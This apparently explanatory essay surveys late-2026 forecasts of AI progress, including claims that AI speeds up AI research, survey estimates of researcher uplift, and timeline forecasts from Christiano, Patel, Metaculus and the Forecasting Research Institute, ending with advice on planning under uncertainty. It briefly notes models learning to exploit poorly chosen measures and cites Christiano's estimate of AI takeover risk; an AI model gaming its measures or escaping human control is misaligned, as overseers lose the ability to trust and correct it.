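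Computing power is one limit, because AI that writes an experiment in a minute doesn't make the experiment run any faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration but did not rule out more computing power for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, having twice the trend level of computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more chips. If it did, some of the acceleration depends on buying hardware, which companies can't speed up just by using their own models.

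Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, using an estimate that AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. He later modeled what such a speedup would imply and found that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. His figures fit a rule that a team needs four times as many people to work twice as fast. By that rule, a sevenfold speedup is equivalent to having 49 times the staff, so about 2% of the researchers with the AI could work as fast as all of them without it.

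When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, the newest AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast (1 ÷ √0.6), and Tadepalli calculates that this would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

The survey is a useful check on claims of sevenfold or twelvefold gains, but it probably understates the total gain. GPT-5.2 could already write a lot of code, so the 1.3 figure excludes any gains researchers had made by then. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than the survey implies.

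Critics also doubt that models have the judgment research needs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. In the first round of their tests, leading agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. That would make experiments far easier, but in Lambert's view it would not make the models themselves dramatically different. Good ideas would become more valuable because they would be easier to carry out.

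Patel answered that AI solved a Millennium problem without showing much ability to ask deep questions. A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of AI research is often choosing what to measure, because models learn to exploit a poor measure. Patel replied with measures that seem hard to cheat, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These measure general ability, but a company also has to know whether its model gives sound legal advice, which no simple score can establish.

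Unreliable agents are less of a problem in a laboratory than in a hospital, because the laboratory's users are experts who can notice mistakes. Unreliability still matters for full automation, because an unsupervised team of agents could waste weeks of expensive computing time because of a mistake like the faulty text limit that GPT-6 Astra set in Epoch AI's tests.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expresses great confidence in AI on tasks that are easy to check, but much less on other tasks. It forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Yet it puts the chance of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%.

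Even a fully automated AI laboratory might not soon produce AI that is good at everything. Tadepalli notes that METR studied only how far AI had automated AI research, so its report doesn't cover the step from there to AI that is good at other work. Other kinds of work may need data that laboratories don't have. Patel expects this step to be quick because AI methods have usually been general. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation, and it now produces text and images of all kinds. Patel also funded a study of training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and most of the gains came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This is decent evidence about learning from text, but robots and medicine also depend on measurements that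 someone has to collect.

Delays caused by customers, regulators and insurers are therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI companies will automate their own research, but delays caused by unreliability are a better one, because unreliability also limits an agent's usefulness inside a laboratory.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Paul Christiano gave one of the shortest forecasts. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under human control, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. Mowshowitz (2026),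 in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI is much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI is at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
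| Erdil, November 2026 | AI is more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents can work like employees | Around 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April to May 2026 | Affordable AI beats most professionals in every desk job | 2050 (median), if it happens before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project, which expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, belongs near the top. Karpathy's and Patel's forecasts are closer than they look. If "by 2030" means the end of that year, Patel allowed about four years. The wait in Amodei's forecast about code had to be roughly doubled. Doubling Patel's gives the start of 2035, near the end of Karpathy's "decade of agents".

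Before METR published its report on Anthropic, about 1,900 people had contributed to a forecast on the site Metaculus of when the first general AI would arrive. The median was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Among other things, the AI has to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine, and direct a robot that builds a complicated model car. One well-designed demonstration is enough to meet the conversation requirement, so this is largely a forecast of capability.

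Metaculus forecasters also expected a "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and a superintelligent one 28 months after that. Adding these medians gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. The forecasts don't necessarily contradict each other, because different groups answered the questions and medians don't add up the way averages do, but the mismatch is a good reason not to build a timeline by adding published medians.

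The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a date 20 years later than Metaculus, but it was answering a stricter question. The AI must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. It must beat a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. More than half of the panel must also agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the median would be several years later than 2050 if the forecast did not assume that the AI arrives before 2100.

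AI systems nearly reached the same panel's year-end forecast while the survey was still open. When it opened on April 20, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours. The experts may therefore have predicted the capability too late, though their 2050 date also accounts for price and for performance in every occupation.

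Kapoor and Narayanan give no date. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word never meant that AI would be unimportant. They were arguing against treating AI as something like a separate species. In November 2026, writing with Bommasani, they call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. They still think that people and organizations will limit the pace of change in society more than AI's capabilities will.

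This view has held up well in ordinary businesses, where most companies report little effect from AI. It would be easier to test if Kapoor and colleagues said how much change, and by what year, would prove them wrong.

A single year without superintelligence can't test a forecast such as Christiano's either. Suppose someone now thinks the chance of superintelligence within a year is equally likely to be 1 in 3 or 1 in 20. If the year passes without it, the probability they give to the 1 in 3 estimate should fall from 50% to about 41%. That change is modest, so forecasters would be overreacting if they treated a 2027 without superintelligence as a refutation.

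### Planning when the dates are uncertain

People who have to plan now should first decide which date matters to them. Mowshowitz lists several that people often mix up, including when an AI gains some ability, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A student choosing a profession mostly needs to know when AI will be widely used, while a government worried about AI-assisted attacks needs to know when the first dangerous system will exist.

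Dangerous abilities can matter long before AI is in wide use, because an attacker doesn't need reliable AI. If an attack works 3% of the time and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts can alert the victim and prevent further tries, but a success rate far too low for a radiology tool may still be enough for an attacker. Attackers also don't need the approvals and training that delay ordinary companies.

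The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by the end of 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. Both figures are well above the roughly 40% chance of human-level AI by 2050 implied by the panel's answers a month earlier. The panel evidently thinks AI could do great harm before it can do most office work.

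The economy can also change slowly even after AI capabilities have advanced quickly. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where clinical trials take years even if AI finds drugs much faster. If finding a drug took four years and testing it took eight, AI that found it instantly would shorten the process only from 12 years to eight. They treat this limit as the start of the analysis and next want to ask how to make trials faster.

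Even forecasters who assume that general AI has arrived expect a wide range of economic results. On Metaculus, the median forecast for average growth in world output five years after such AI is 7.4% a year, which would double output in about ten years. But the low end of the range is 3.4%, not far above normal growth today. The median forecast for the share of Americans with jobs at that point is about 40%, compared with about 60% now. Only 35 people answered the first question and 28 the second, so the figures are rough.

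A good plan should work whether or not the decisive events happen in 2027. Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than that and plans with no fallback if progress takes longer. Strengthening society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, which Kapoor and colleagues call the most neglected defense, is useful in either case.

Exact probabilities often matter less than the consequences of being wrong. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at 20%. According to Patel, the two agreed that this wasn't a huge difference and that the world needs a workable plan in either case. By either estimate, a precaution that would prevent the whole loss from such an event is worth taking if it costs less than 20% of that loss. The two would disagree only about more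 expensive precautions.

Preparation time also affects when a company should act on a forecast. An AI company that needs two years to protect its models from theft has to start now to be ready by the end of 2028, even if it thinks there is only a 20% chance of needing the protection by then. A company that wants to hand its bookkeeping to an agent can wait until it has seen one do the job for a few months, because it loses only those months' savings by waiting.
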